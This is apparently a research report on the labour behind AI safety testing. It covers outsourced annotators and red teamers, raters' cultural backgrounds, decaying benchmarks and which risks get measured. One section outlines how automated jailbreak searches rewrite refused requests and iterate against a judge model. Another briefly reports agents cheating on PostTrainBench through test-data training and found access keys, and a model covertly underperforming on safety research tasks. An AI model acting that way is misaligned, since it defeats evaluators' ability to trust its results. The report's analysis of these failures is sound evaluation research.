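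On April 27, 2026, Covalen told staff that another 720 jobs were at risk. The Journal reports that more than 500 of them were in AI annotation, and the rest were in moderation, quality analysis and management. Meta had announced in March that it would use more AI for moderation and rely less on outside suppliers. According to RTÉ's *Strike action at outsourcing firm Covalen begins*, workers planned pickets at the Dublin office and two more days of strikes in May.

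In Ireland, the legal minimum redundancy payment is two weeks' pay for each year of service plus one week, with weekly pay capped at €600. Someone on the average salary who had worked at Covalen for exactly two years would get €3,000, and someone with less service would get nothing. The Journal's *Covalen workers vote to strike* reports the workers' estimate that about 400 of the 720 would get nothing, including 58 who were weeks short of two years. If so, more than half had worked there for less than two years. Covalen said it had always valued direct engagement with its employees.

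Some of these workers can't easily take a similar job elsewhere. The former annotator who spoke to the Irish Examiner said contracts can bar people from working for the same client for six months after a layoff, even through another agency. Migrants on a general employment permit have six months to find a new job. A Covalen annotator on this permit could therefore lose her right to stay in Ireland before she could work on Meta's projects again.

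The first round of cuts may also have affected which languages Covalen could test in. The Irish Times' *Striking workers at Covalen critical of ‘bargain basement’ consultation on redundancies* (2026) reports that redeployed workers mainly had longer service or spoke European languages in high demand. That makes business sense but puts speakers of less profitable languages at greater risk.

Organizing is difficult when workers cannot talk openly about their jobs. The OpenAI contractors spoke to Cox anonymously because they were not allowed to speak to the press, and Katya feared retaliation. In Tech Policy Press' *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, a worker recalls that Meta emptied the task queue around midnight on the day an exposé appeared. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* reports that Meta dropped a contractor after a Swedish investigation revealed that the contractor's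 workers in Kenya had viewed private footage from Meta's smart glasses. Neither case proves that Meta retaliated, but workers who know of them have good reason to keep quiet.

Still, some workers do organize. More than 300 Covalen workers belong to the CWU, and over 100 voted to strike in May. In Nairobi, the 800-member Data Labelers Association, whose vice-president is Kanyugi, planned a code of conduct for the big labeling platforms. Kenya has no law on annotation work, so the code would depend on the platforms' cooperation.

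### Psychological strain

Researchers know more about the mental health of content moderators than about that of red teamers. Moderators have developed post-traumatic stress disorder after long exposure to violent and abusive material. Gillespie and colleagues say there is little direct research on red teamers, but expect them to face similar dangers, citing a study in which red teamers, moderators and labelers reported similar difficulties. Zhang and colleagues say the hazards probably vary widely with how the work is organized.

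Unlike moderators, who review what other people have made, red teamers have to invent the abuse themselves and then judge whether the model's response is also abusive. Gillespie and colleagues warn that this can cause moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own ethics. Some contractors on Meta's teenage-account project feared they might be generating or preserving child abuse material. Two lawyers who reviewed examples for WIRED concluded that the material did not meet the legal definition, but the contractors did not have that assessment when they did the work.

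Time pressure can add to the strain. Sawyer had to finish dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes, and told the Guardian that this led to anxiety and panic attacks. She said her employer provided no mental health support. Participants in China described a similar lack of support to Ren and colleagues. One said staff had to take responsibility for their own mental health, and another felt he was harming his colleagues by exposing them to the material.

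Employers can warn workers about upsetting content, let them refuse it, or encourage breaks. Counseling is useful too, but organizers of public events have wrongly assumed that nobody needed a counselor because nobody used one. A worker with a strict quota may not have time for an appointment. The right to refuse a task also gives a migrant little protection if she could lose her job, and then her permit, for using it.

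There is little evidence about who gets the worst material. One woman who works for an online retailer told Ren and colleagues that men had originally done most of her team's testing for AI-generated pornography. A senior colleague said it had affected his sex life, and a manager said such work could harm men's health. Managers then gradually moved all of it to women. Ren and colleagues add that managers saw women as more stable and less likely to quit.

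This is one person's account of one workplace, and only two of the 17 people in the study were women, so it can't establish that companies generally give sexual material to women. But it shows how protecting some staff can pass the harm to others, since a manager who thinks the material is too damaging for men has no obvious reason to think it is safe for women.

### Why raters' backgrounds matter

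Suppose a company asks ten people, seven Americans and three Nigerians, whether a chatbot's answers are safe. Each answer gets the label that most of them choose.

| Chatbot's answer | "Unsafe" votes from 7 Americans | "Unsafe" votes from 3 Nigerians | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to build a bomb | 7 | 3 | Unsafe |
| Explains how to cook rice | 0 | 0 | Safe |
| Urges a young man in Kano to tell his neighbors he is gay | 1 | 3 | Safe |

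All three Nigerians object to the last answer because they know the man could face prison or violence. But only four of the ten votes are "unsafe," so the answer is labeled "safe," and the label doesn't show that the Nigerians were unanimous. With seven equally worried Nigerians and three Americans, the answer would be labeled "unsafe," although the danger to the man would be the same.

Researchers can't look for such disagreements unless they record who the raters are. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) looked for safety datasets with this information by following citations from prominent datasets and searching major conferences for the words "culture," "dataset" and "safety." Of the 1,062 candidates they found, only eight reported both demographic details, such as age and gender, and where the raters came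 from.

The team then tested whether culture helps to predict ratings once age, gender and, where available, ethnicity are known. They grouped countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about their beliefs. For ratings on a scale, their model was in essence:

rating = baseline + demographics + cultural zone + rater's own tendency + item + chance

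The rater's own tendency accounts for some people being stricter than others, and the item term accounts for content that nearly everyone finds worse. If culture matters, adding the zone to the model should explain some of the differences between raters previously attributed to personal strictness.

The second column of the table shows how much of those differences the zone explained. The last column shows how many items probably seemed unsafe to a majority in only one of four broad cultural groups.

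| Dataset and what people rated | Rater differences explained by zone | Items unsafe to one group only |
|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames: stereotypes in AI images | 18.5% | Not comparable |
| DICES-990: chatbot conversations | 6.5% | 13.1% |
| D3: offensive text | 4.8% | 10.9% |
| Severity: seriousness of harmful topics | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| NLPositionality: hate speech | 2.1%, not significant | 11.1% (1 of 9) |
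| CREHate: toxic text | 1.1% | 11.1% |
| PRISM: chatbot conversations | 1.1% | Not comparable |
| DIVE: AI images | None | 13.9% |

Adding the zone significantly improved predictions in six of the eight datasets. On average, it explained 4.6 percent of the remaining differences between raters, but CulturalFrames raises that average considerably. Raters from each culture saw different images in that dataset, so some of the apparent cultural effect may come from the images. The median is about 2.7 percent, so where raters come from does little to predict how strict they are overall.

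People can still disagree sharply about particular items. In D3, a comment attacking the Roman Catholic Church offended all five raters from countries with traditional but individualistic values and none of the eight from countries with secular, individualistic values. A majority vote among those 13 people would label the comment inoffensive.

Saakyan and colleagues estimate that roughly 10 percent of items are unsafe to just one group, but this figure depends on a generous threshold. They counted a group's opinion with as few as three votes, and an item qualified if the estimated chance that it was unsafe to just one group exceeded 50 percent. If two of three raters in one group called an item unsafe and none of three in another did, the estimated chance would be 64 percent, so the item would qualify on thin evidence of a cultural divide. With a threshold of 70 percent, the share falls to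 about 3 percent.

The paper also concludes that a narrow pool of raters could miss about 10 percent of unsafe items, but that figure is a share of all items, including safe ones. Leaving out one group would miss only the items that this group alone found unsafe. In D3, leaving out raters from traditional countries that prioritize survival over self-expression would miss 289 items, or 6.5 percent. Still, even at 3 percent, a company that tests millions of answers would have many serious mistakes.

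Recruiting more diverse workers would help, as long as companies record the right details about them. Someone who grew up in Brazil and works in Dublin would count as Irish in a dataset that records only country of residence. Saakyan and colleagues prefer to record the country where someone was born or has lived longest. They distrust nationality because people with more than one may report whichever earns them more on a crowd-work platform. They also found language models too unreliable to replace raters from different cultures.

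A company that recruits diverse raters still has to decide what to do when they disagree. If it blocked every answer that any group found unsafe, its chatbot might refuse to criticize the Catholic Church, but always following the majority could endanger the man in Kano. If the company kept each group's votes separate, it could treat a warning about physical danger differently from an objection to an opinion.

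### What different testers find

Experts can recognize dangers that other people would miss. SecureBio's specialists discovered that a version of GPT-6.2 Astra would help users evade DNA-order checks, a test few untrained people would have known to try. But experts are scarce, and their specialties limit what they look for. OpenAI recruited more than 50 experts to test GPT-4, mostly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms. On a small panel, one person's judgment can strongly affect the result, as when one of three chemists thought Mythos 5.1 was no more useful than a textbook.

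Crowd workers can try far more variations, and they need no special training to notice an insult or a threat. In Anthropic's early project, however, the same workers both provoked the chatbot and judged its answers. A worker who did not know a medicine's safe dose could have received a fatal recommendation and marked it harmless.

Public events attract people whom companies might never hire. The organizers at DEF CON removed technical barriers so that novices, including children, could take part. These participants may ask questions that a professional wouldn't think of. But people who attend a hacking conference are self-selected, and they can't make a company fix what they find. Gillespie and colleagues warn against asking people from marginalized groups to relive discrimination for free so that a company can improve its product.

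Ordinary users find problems that arise in real life, and they far outnumber the testers any vendor could hire. ChatGPT's feedback menu lets them report problems such as factual errors. But users can report only the errors they notice. A parent who asks about a child's medicine usually doesn't know the answer, so she may not notice a wrong one. A teenager in crisis is also unlikely to fill in a feedback form, which is a good reason for trained adults to test those conversations before release.

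Some companies combine these groups. A contract red teamer told Ren and colleagues that his firm recruited unusually aggressive users and placed them among its professionals. These users would be better at finding what a determined troublemaker can do than what happens to a worried parent who trusts the first answer.

### The case for outsourcing

Vendors can quickly supply people whose skills an AI company needs only briefly, such as nurses to review medical answers for two weeks. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and it stresses its experts' judgment and its efforts to catch people who use AI. An outside workforce can also include people from many countries if the client asks for them. Workers may benefit too. Even in their critical report, AWU-CWA and TechEquity acknowledge that workers value flexible and accessible work.

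Outsourcing also saves money, partly because the vendor's workers tend to have fewer protections and less job security. Christy Hoffman, who leads the international union federation UNI Global, told The Irish Times that responsibility gets pushed down the supply chain and workers suffer as a result.

The flexibility argument is convincing for rare expertise and short projects. It is weaker for Covalen, where hundreds of people did steady work for Meta from an office in Dublin. Meta could use a vendor and still require counseling, a way to report badly designed tests, and decent redundancy pay. Accenture and Genpact, two other outsourcing firms in Ireland, have offered laid-off workers more than the legal minimum.

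## Who keeps the work going: careers, maintenance and automation

When a vendor's project ends, the raters move on, but the test they helped build can stay in use for years. Somebody has to repair its software, correct its answers and replace questions that models have learned, but often nobody seems to. Solanke's 2026 catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks lists 137 "stale" code repositories on GitHub and 96 "stale" datasets on Hugging Face.

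### When an untouched test still works

Those counts are 70 and 49 percent of the whole catalogue. The rates are probably higher among the benchmarks that are on those sites. Röttger and colleagues found that half of their 144 datasets were available only on GitHub. If half of Solanke's benchmarks were also only on GitHub, nearly all of those with a dataset on Hugging Face would be stale.

Solanke's paper does not define "stale," so the figures are hard to interpret. A common measure is the time since the last change. GitHub's *Announcing the Stale Repos Action* (2023) describes a tool that flags repositories nobody has changed for a set number of days, with 365 as its example. Under that rule, even a test that had no flaws at release would count as stale after a year without changes.

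Some researchers deliberately leave a test unchanged. The published version of *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which tests software for detecting malicious add-ons for AI agents, is frozen so that later results remain comparable. Anyone can add a new detector's score without changing the data, but corrected labels have to go into a new release.

Suppose a university team published the test of medical advice in 2023 and has not updated it since. The correct answer to its question about giving a feverish child a second dose of paracetamol after an hour has probably not changed. But the test can become unusable without anyone editing it if its software stops running, its grader starts working differently, models learn the answers, or the questions no longer cover what parents ask.

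### How tests break on their own

Software is the easiest part to check. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to run 31 safety benchmarks from 2022 to 2024 that covered jailbreaks, hallucination and hidden instructions that hijack a model. Two doctoral researchers separately followed each benchmark's instructions, with a four-hour limit for setup and debugging, and the team kept the better result.

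The paper reports that only 12 of the 31 benchmarks (39 percent) ran without changes. Another nine ran after repairs, three never ran, and seven had no public code. The most common faults were mismatched versions of software libraries and file paths that didn't exist. For example, OpenAI once overhauled the library that programs use to query its models, and a test written for the old version could crash if its instructions didn't say which version to install.

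Most of these faults are easy to fix, but two teams may fix the same test differently. Their published scores could then share a benchmark name without being comparable, and readers would have no way to tell.

Many tests also rely on a grader owned by another organization. Since 2017 Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered Perspective, a free tool that scores how toxic a text is. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw gives December 31, 2026, as the last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

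Even while Perspective was running, Jigsaw undermined some tests by retraining it without always telling users. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a popular set of prompts for testing toxicity. About 10,000 prompts previously labelled toxic became non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49 percent. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on another benchmark, so a model could rise or fall without having changed.

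Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets to preserve some of the record. The archive will help researchers interpret old results, but they can't use it to test new models because it doesn't include scores for those models' answers.

Even a test that runs perfectly may stop distinguishing between models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this in 60 benchmarks, most of them tests of ability rather than safety. They compared the best and fifth-best scores on each:

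R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation = exp(−R²)

The index approaches 1 when the gap between the top models' scores is small compared with the likely error in those scores. Akhtar and colleagues give 29 of the 60 benchmarks an index of 0.7 or above, which they call high or very high saturation.

This count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate the error. Suppose the best model scores 95 percent on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 93 percent. By the usual formula, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 percentage points and the index is 0.24, which counts as low. But to prevent huge tests from dominating the results, they calculate the error as if a test had only the square root of its number of questions. With 20 questions instead of 400, the error is 7.5 points and the index is 0.93, which counts as very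 high.

Using the full number of questions instead made little difference to the order of the benchmarks, but only 18 percent of them stayed in the same category. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for showing that half of them are saturated. Larger tests also had lower saturation, but this partly follows from the formula, because more questions mean a smaller error.

Hiding the questions did not seem to slow saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks hid them, so this is weak evidence against the practice. Yu and colleagues still recommend that developers design tests that resist leaks and check whether models have already seen the test items.

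Saturation can also be a good sign. If every leading chatbot warns the parent against the second dose, the team behind the medical test can keep it as an inexpensive check that new models haven't become worse. But chatbots that had memorized the published answers would get the same scores. The team could test for this by writing 50 new questions of similar difficulty. If the models did much worse on these, memorization would explain much of their old scores.

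Tests can also become outdated as the world changes. One benchmark developer told Li and colleagues that bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic had recently become common online. A medical test from a few years ago could have correct answers to all its questions but no questions about these drugs.

The field has no agreed rule for when to retire a test rather than repair it. Akhtar and colleagues advise developers to set the conditions for revision or retirement when they design the test. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) argues that replacing a test can now be fairly quick, since developers can run the new one on existing models without retraining them. Once a company withdraws an old model, however, nobody outside the company can run the new test on it.

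### Why upkeep fails

Li and colleagues interviewed five benchmark developers, only one of whom regularly updated his work. He estimated an expiration date for every dataset he published and treated updates as a recurring cost. The other four had not updated their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to, mainly because updates took time and money and brought them little reward. One of them, who worked on mental health, would have needed new data that was hard to get. Online communities also kept finding new ways around the safeguards meant to spot harmful content.

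Research careers reward creating new tests more than maintaining old ones. A researcher can publish a paper on a new test, but may have nothing to put on a résumé after spending a month fixing an old one. Chu and colleagues found no significant link between how often researchers updated a benchmark and how often others cited it. Citations correlated much more strongly, at 0.71, with the prominence of the benchmark's best-known author.

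Some of the evidence is encouraging. Benchmarks whose code ran without changes had more citations than those with no public code, so usable software may bring some credit. Researchers also updated benchmarks more often than other code from the same areas of safety research. Chu and colleagues studied only 31 benchmarks, so they could easily have missed a modest reward for maintenance.

A test usually outlasts the job and the grant that produced it. A doctoral student who publishes a benchmark in her third year may have graduated before a software update breaks it, and her next employer has little reason to let her fix it. Hartmann and colleagues point out that grants end long before the need for maintenance does, and that academics tend to treat maintenance as a service to others rather than as research. China's abandoned tests suggest that the problem isn't limited to Western universities.

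### One attempt to share the burden

Researchers can avoid some of this trouble by maintaining tests together. Inspect Evals, launched in 2024, is a public library of tests that run on Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect itself. According to AISI, Apollo Research gave up its own testing software after trying Inspect for three months, because some of Inspect's features would have taken Apollo months to build.

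Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe how the library grew to more than 70 tests. One manager supervised five to 10 volunteers for five weeks. Each volunteer wrote a plan, adapted a published test to the library's format and had a partner check the result. They then ran the new version on a leading model to see whether the score came within 5 percent of the original score. Often the scores differed by more than that, because the original researchers hadn't published all their settings.

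To save money, volunteers often ran only 10 to 20 percent of the questions, or as many as $100 would pay for. Such partial runs make the check unreliable for small tests. If a model scores 80 percent on a 500-question test and a volunteer runs 50 of the questions, the result will differ from the full score by more than five points roughly a third of the time, even if the copy is perfect. The volunteers also had to repeat their manual checks whenever somebody updated a test.

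The library soon became important to government testers. *Inspect Evals*, a donation appeal from Arcadia Impact, the nonprofit that maintained the library, lists AISI, CAISI, METR and RAND among the library's users. AISI paid for most of the work. For the autumn of 2025, Arcadia asked for enough money to go from 1.5 full-time workers to three, but budget limits and a new tax requirement left it with 1.2. It expected to have about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer most requests on schedule.

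Eight staff members at AISI and CAISI gave Arcadia detailed feedback on the library. Users complained that some tests crashed and others failed without warning, so they had to do their own checks before relying on a result. Several institutions could therefore be paying people to check the same test.

Arcadia asked the public for $50,000 to cover the gap, and donors on Manifund's website supplied it. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote that a large funder should be providing hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Arcadia's request was tiny for AI safety philanthropy, since Coefficient Giving alone gave about 8,000 times as much to AI and other catastrophic risks that year. The shortage therefore arose more because no funder considered this upkeep their job than because the field lacked money.

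The Inspect Evals library now has more than 120 tests, but it stopped accepting code for new ones on May 8, 2026. *About the Register* explains that maintaining them all in one package was "not sustainable." Researchers now keep their code in their own repositories and submit a short file pointing users to it. This prevents an update to one test from breaking another, but it returns the upkeep to the people who wrote the tests, who often stop maintaining them.

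The older tests remain in the library. Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* lists the London nonprofit as their current maintainer and says that only approved contributors may now submit code changes. Anyone else who finds a fault can report it and upload records that show the problem. This protects the maintainers' time, but students without approval can no longer learn the work by submitting fixes.

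A test can also stay in use after its original owner loses interest in it. Meta started Dynabench, a platform for building tests that change over time, and transferred it in 2022 to MLCommons, an industry nonprofit. Hartmann and colleagues want computing and communication societies to set up a permanent group that could take over other abandoned tools, but they have not estimated what it would cost.

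### Where testers go

Companies could make outside tests harder to maintain by hiring away the people who maintain them. Public information is better on training and hiring than on departures or pay, so nobody can fully measure how people move into and out of this work.

Training programs supply people to both AI companies and government. The *Annual Report 2025* of GovAI, an institute that studies AI governance, lists a record 74 participants in its three-month fellowship. People from GovAI's programs went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and AISI, among other places. In September 2026, BlueDot Impact took over Coefficient Giving's grants for people changing careers, and Manifund expects BlueDot to give away $11 million this year.

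Some useful work still depends on very short grants. In Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to inspect*, a programmer asks for another $10,000 to continue for a month while he looks for lasting support. Another organization had already based two software packages on his work. Someone in that position has good reason to accept a steady job at an AI company, even if it pays no more.

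OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo is the clearest case of an AI developer absorbing outside testers. Frontier testing also lost a team when Haize Labs was sold, but the buyer was not an AI developer.

People also move the other way. Jay Bailey spent about 20 months as a research engineer at AISI before Arcadia hired him to lead the technical work on Inspect Evals. Another Inspect Evals engineer was also a contractor for Anthropic. The co-authorship study found that many of the best-connected researchers had changed employers mid-career, so some of these moves may help ideas spread.

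Outside testing has grown. AISI's technical staff has roughly tripled since May 2024, and FAR.AI has been trying to double its research team. The funders that Manifund tracks expect to give about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, although much of that will pay for work other than testing. Companies may be hiring staff away from the outside groups, but not fast enough to shrink them.

An organization can gain staff while losing experience. Suppose a nonprofit has 20 testers with five years' experience each. An AI company hires 10 of them, and the nonprofit replaces them with 20 new graduates. The nonprofit now has 30 testers instead of 20, but their combined experience has fallen from 100 years to 50. The remaining veterans must also train the newcomers, which leaves them less time to maintain old tests.

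New nonprofits can also draw staff away from existing testing organizations. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving invited founders to start AI safety organizations, with grants that range from $200,000 to more than $200 million. These new organizations will need experienced testers too, and may recruit them from METR or AISI as readily as OpenAI would. To tell whether companies are the main cause of departures, outsiders would need to know how many people leave each testing organization every year, how senior they are and where they go.

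### How AI models write tests

AI models could reduce the need for people at several stages of evaluation. Computers have long helped write tests, often by filling in templates. HolisticBias, for example, combines 26 sentence patterns with about 600 descriptions of people to make 459,800 test cases. Tests made this way are large but repetitive, and people have to choose every phrase in them.

Language models can write an entire safety test. Röttger and colleagues found that 21 of the 102 datasets released in 2023 and 2024 consisted entirely of prompts or multiple-choice questions written by a model, most often a version of GPT-3.5. There seems to be no comparable count for later datasets. Other teams combine human-written and model-written prompts. One started with a small set of cyberattack instructions written by experts and used a Llama model to expand it to 1,000 prompts.

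The team behind the medical test could do the same:

1. A doctor writes 20 sample questions and explains what would make each answer dangerous.
2. A language model writes 2,000 variations with different medicines, ages and symptoms.
3. A program removes near-duplicates, and another model discards questions that make no sense.
4. The doctor checks a sample of what remains and corrects the scoring rule.

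The method is cheap and makes it easier to replace leaked questions every few months. But the variations depend on the model's training data. If a home remedy common in Mombasa is missing from that data, none of the 2,000 questions will mention it, and a doctor who checks only a sample may not notice the gap. However, Yu and colleagues cite research in which tests written by language models found failures that people had not anticipated.

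### How AI models attack and grade

An automated attack usually begins with a request that the target model refuses. An attacking model rewrites the request, perhaps as a scene in a novel or a question from a nurse. The target answers, and a judge, usually a third model, scores how harmful the answer is. The attacker keeps the more promising versions and changes them again until one succeeds or the budget runs out. Yu and colleagues name GPTFuzz and WildTeaming as examples of this kind of search.

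An automated search for attacks will exploit the judge's mistakes as well as the target model's. If the judge wrongly marks 1 percent of harmless answers as harmful, 1,000 harmless answers will produce about 10 false successes, and the attacker will then focus on variations of those 10. A person has to read the answers marked as harmful before the team reports that the attack worked.

Grading works similarly. A program gives the grader the question, the target's answer and the scoring rule, and the grader returns a label, sometimes with a reason. The program then adds up the labels. This takes seconds and costs little, so a team can grade every answer instead of a sample.

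Evidence on how well automated graders agree with people is mixed. The grader that Yu and colleagues tested usually agreed with an expert, but the sample was very small. Perspective has a longer and worse record. One study cited by Hartmann and colleagues compared its scores with human judgments of incivility in tweets by members of Congress. Its best F1 score, a measure that penalizes both false alarms and misses, was 0.33. A tool would get that score if only a third of the tweets it flagged were uncivil and it found only a third of the uncivil ones.

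Perspective is older and simpler than the language models that now grade most answers, and its makers designed it to detect toxicity, not political incivility. Its record is therefore a poor guide to how accurate current graders are, though it is more useful for understanding what happens when people trust a grader for years without checking it on each new use. In another study, Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a toxicity score of 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97.

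Using the same tool at several stages can hide its errors. Some developers used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data and then to grade the finished model. Perspective tends to flag harmless text in African-American English, so this could remove much of that dialect from the training data and then give the model a better score for avoiding it. Something similar could happen if one company's models wrote a test, took it and graded it. A team can reduce this risk by using a grader from another company, but models trained on much of the same internet text may still miss the same problems.

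AI systems that carry out whole investigations need testing too. AuditBench, a benchmark in Solanke's catalogue, gives these systems models with hidden behaviors and measures how often they find the behaviors. In PostTrainBench, where agents try to improve another model, some agents cheated by training it on the test data or using access keys they found. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models did worse on work framed as safety research without disclosing it. Evaluators who hand the whole process to an AI system therefore need an independent way to check its work.

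### What still needs people

Keeping old code running is one of the better uses of automation. Coding agents can often fix mismatched libraries and missing files, the most common faults Chu and colleagues found. Inspect Evals already has some checks that agents can run. Agents could make many of the 137 stale repositories usable again with little effort, but somebody would need to compare the repaired tests' results with the original ones, because an agent might get a test to run by changing what it measures.

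People are also still useful for reviewing test records. Abbas and colleagues had contributors examine the records by hand when an agent failed every task, because a broken tool can make a capable model look harmless. An AI reviewer could do much of this, but a person should check some of the records it marks as normal as well as those it flags, since checking only flagged records would not reveal the problems it misses.

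Deciding what counts as harm is harder to delegate. A model can collect new medical guidance and suggest a change to the answer key, but a doctor must confirm that the new answer is safe, and Swahili speakers must judge whether a parent would understand it. When people disagree, as the raters did about the man in Kano, someone has to choose whose objection counts and explain why.

Automation therefore shifts the greatest need for maintenance funding from programming to subject expertise. Once an agent can repair the code overnight, a funder who wants to maintain the medical test would do better to pay a pediatrician for a few days each year than to hire another programmer.

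## How the distribution of work affects which risks are measured

Together, funders' hiring choices could determine which dangers evaluators measure. A funder could hire a pediatrician to improve tests of medical advice, or spend the same money on a virologist to improve tests of whether models can help someone make a biological weapon.

The claim that the distribution of work affects which risks are measured is a causal one. It means that testers with other employers, funders and home countries would have measured different risks, even if AI systems were exactly as dangerous as they are now. The fact that biosecurity groups test for biological risks does not establish this, because if pathogens are among the worst dangers, sensible testers anywhere would eventually have tested for biological risks too.

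### How testers could shape the agenda

Funding is the simplest way that the distribution of work affects which risks are measured. Open Philanthropy funded LAB-Bench and Cybench, and the British and American institutes later ran both tests on unreleased models. If it had funded tests of medical advice instead, the institutes might have run those.

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) argues that past grants favored technical work on alignment, citing OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and AISI's Alignment Project. Two programs with "alignment" in their names are weak evidence of a general preference. The paper's argument about cost is stronger. A computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. A funder with $200,000 could pay for one study of whether chatbots make lonely people lonelier, or for 200 computational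 papers.

Funders also have beliefs about which dangers matter. Roytburg and Miller write that much of the direction of AI safety research comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats preventing human extinction as a moral priority. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who studied the safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found close-knit networks that rely heavily on trust and reputation, and saw a risk that members would think too much alike. An ethnography can show how a community reaches agreement, but it can't establish whether the community has agreed on the wrong risks.

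Access limits what people can test. Only developers have their users' conversations, their safety incident reports and most of their internal results. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* argues that this keeps outsiders from studying harms that arise in everyday use, and adds that companies typically want to approve what academic partners publish. A psychologist who suspects that a chatbot makes users more dependent over several months can't check without such records, but she can run a thousand prompts about stereotypes on the public version right away.

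Authors and raters also have to recognize a harm before they can measure it. The teachers and students behind HESEIA knew stereotypes that computer scientists had missed, and American raters might not have noticed the danger to the man in Kano.

Legal pressure can steer testing too. Yu and colleagues offer a rough way to estimate it for one kind of failure, helping users infringe copyright:

expected yearly liability = failure rate × share of such queries × chance of a lawsuit × queries per year × average damages

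For a medium-sized platform running GPT-4 Turbo, their figures give an expected liability of 0.006 × 0.01 × 0.002 × 3.6 million × $31,591, or about $14,000. They call this nontrivial, but it would pay for perhaps a month of an engineer's time. A platform with a hundred times as many queries would face $1.4 million, so fear of lawsuits should influence the largest companies' tests far more than a start-up's. That fear can also discourage testing, because a company that documents a harm creates evidence that a plaintiff could use against it.

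Once a test is popular, it attracts more work because researchers who use it don't have to persuade reviewers that its questions make sense.

### Severity and ease of measurement

Who does the testing may also hardly matter, because almost anyone would start with the most severe risks and those that are easiest to measure.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies monitor two to four kinds of risk, drawn from hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk. It should be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm should be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A company that applied these criteria would test for engineered pathogens before gender stereotypes, regardless of who worked there.

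But neither company explains why the risks it leaves out fail the criteria. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, an Emirati technology company, scored above 10 percent for documenting such exclusions. The criteria also reflect a choice. A hiring system that rejects qualified women slightly too often can harm many people, but it would probably fail the last criterion however large the total harm became, because the harm is gradual and an employer can partly correct it.

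Agreement between countries is better evidence that a risk's severity affects whether it is measured. The Beijing institute behind ForesightSafety Bench tests for many of the same dangers as evaluators in London and San Francisco, despite differences in government, language and funding. However, these groups read one another's papers, which weakens the evidence.

Ease of measurement probably also has a large effect on which risks are measured. In the sample used by *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine, finance and legal liability. If commercial incentives were the main reason for the companies' low share, the universities' share should have been much higher. These figures come from keyword searches of papers by five companies and six American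 universities, and they leave out Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards, which report much of those companies' testing.

How easy a risk is to measure depends partly on earlier decisions. A model's skill in virology became easy to measure only after someone paid specialists to write the questions. A company may truthfully say that it tests for weapons risks because good tests exist, but those tests may exist because of what a funder believed five years ago.

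### What developers report about social impacts

Reuel and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of how developers and outsiders report on models' social impacts. They examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 later sources, of which 211 came entirely from third parties. They scored each source from 0 to 3 on each of seven social impacts. A score of 0 meant no mention, 1 a vague mention, 2 concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 enough detail to understand the results in context.

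Developers' own reporting scored 0.77 on average, and third-party reporting scored 2.64. The table shows how often developers covered each topic at release, how their scores changed in 2025, and how many third-party results the team found. Each model tested counts as a separate result, so one paper can supply many.

| Topic | Release reports that cover it | Average score, April–June 2025 | Average score, July–September 2025 | Outside results |
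|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 0.32 | 1.09 | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 0.55 | 1.36 | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 35% | 0.55 | 0.82 | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 41% | 0.27 | 0.18 | 154 |
| Privacy | 17% | 0.00 | 0.64 | 162 |
| Financial costs | 46% | 0.27 | 0.55 | 164 |
| Labor conditions in labeling and moderation | 8% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

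The release reports covered labor conditions least often, in 15 of 186. Outside evaluators also covered topics unevenly, with about half of their results concerning sensitive content.

Developers had reported more in earlier years. Meta, for example, described its tests for bias in detail when it released OPT and the first two Llama models, but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest release in the sample. The average score across all topics had fallen to 0.28 by the second quarter of 2025, then recovered to 0.66 in the third. Environmental reporting continued to decline, and labor reporting stayed at zero. The third-quarter average covers only 11 models, so a single model with full marks on every topic would have added 0.27 to it. The recovery may reflect which developers happened to release models that summer.

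Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people, five of them at companies, to find out why developers leave things out. One company employee said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." The same person said that bias is "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said companies leave out environmental impacts because they don't want to look bad. A university researcher said companies concentrate on toxic content because it threatens their reputation.

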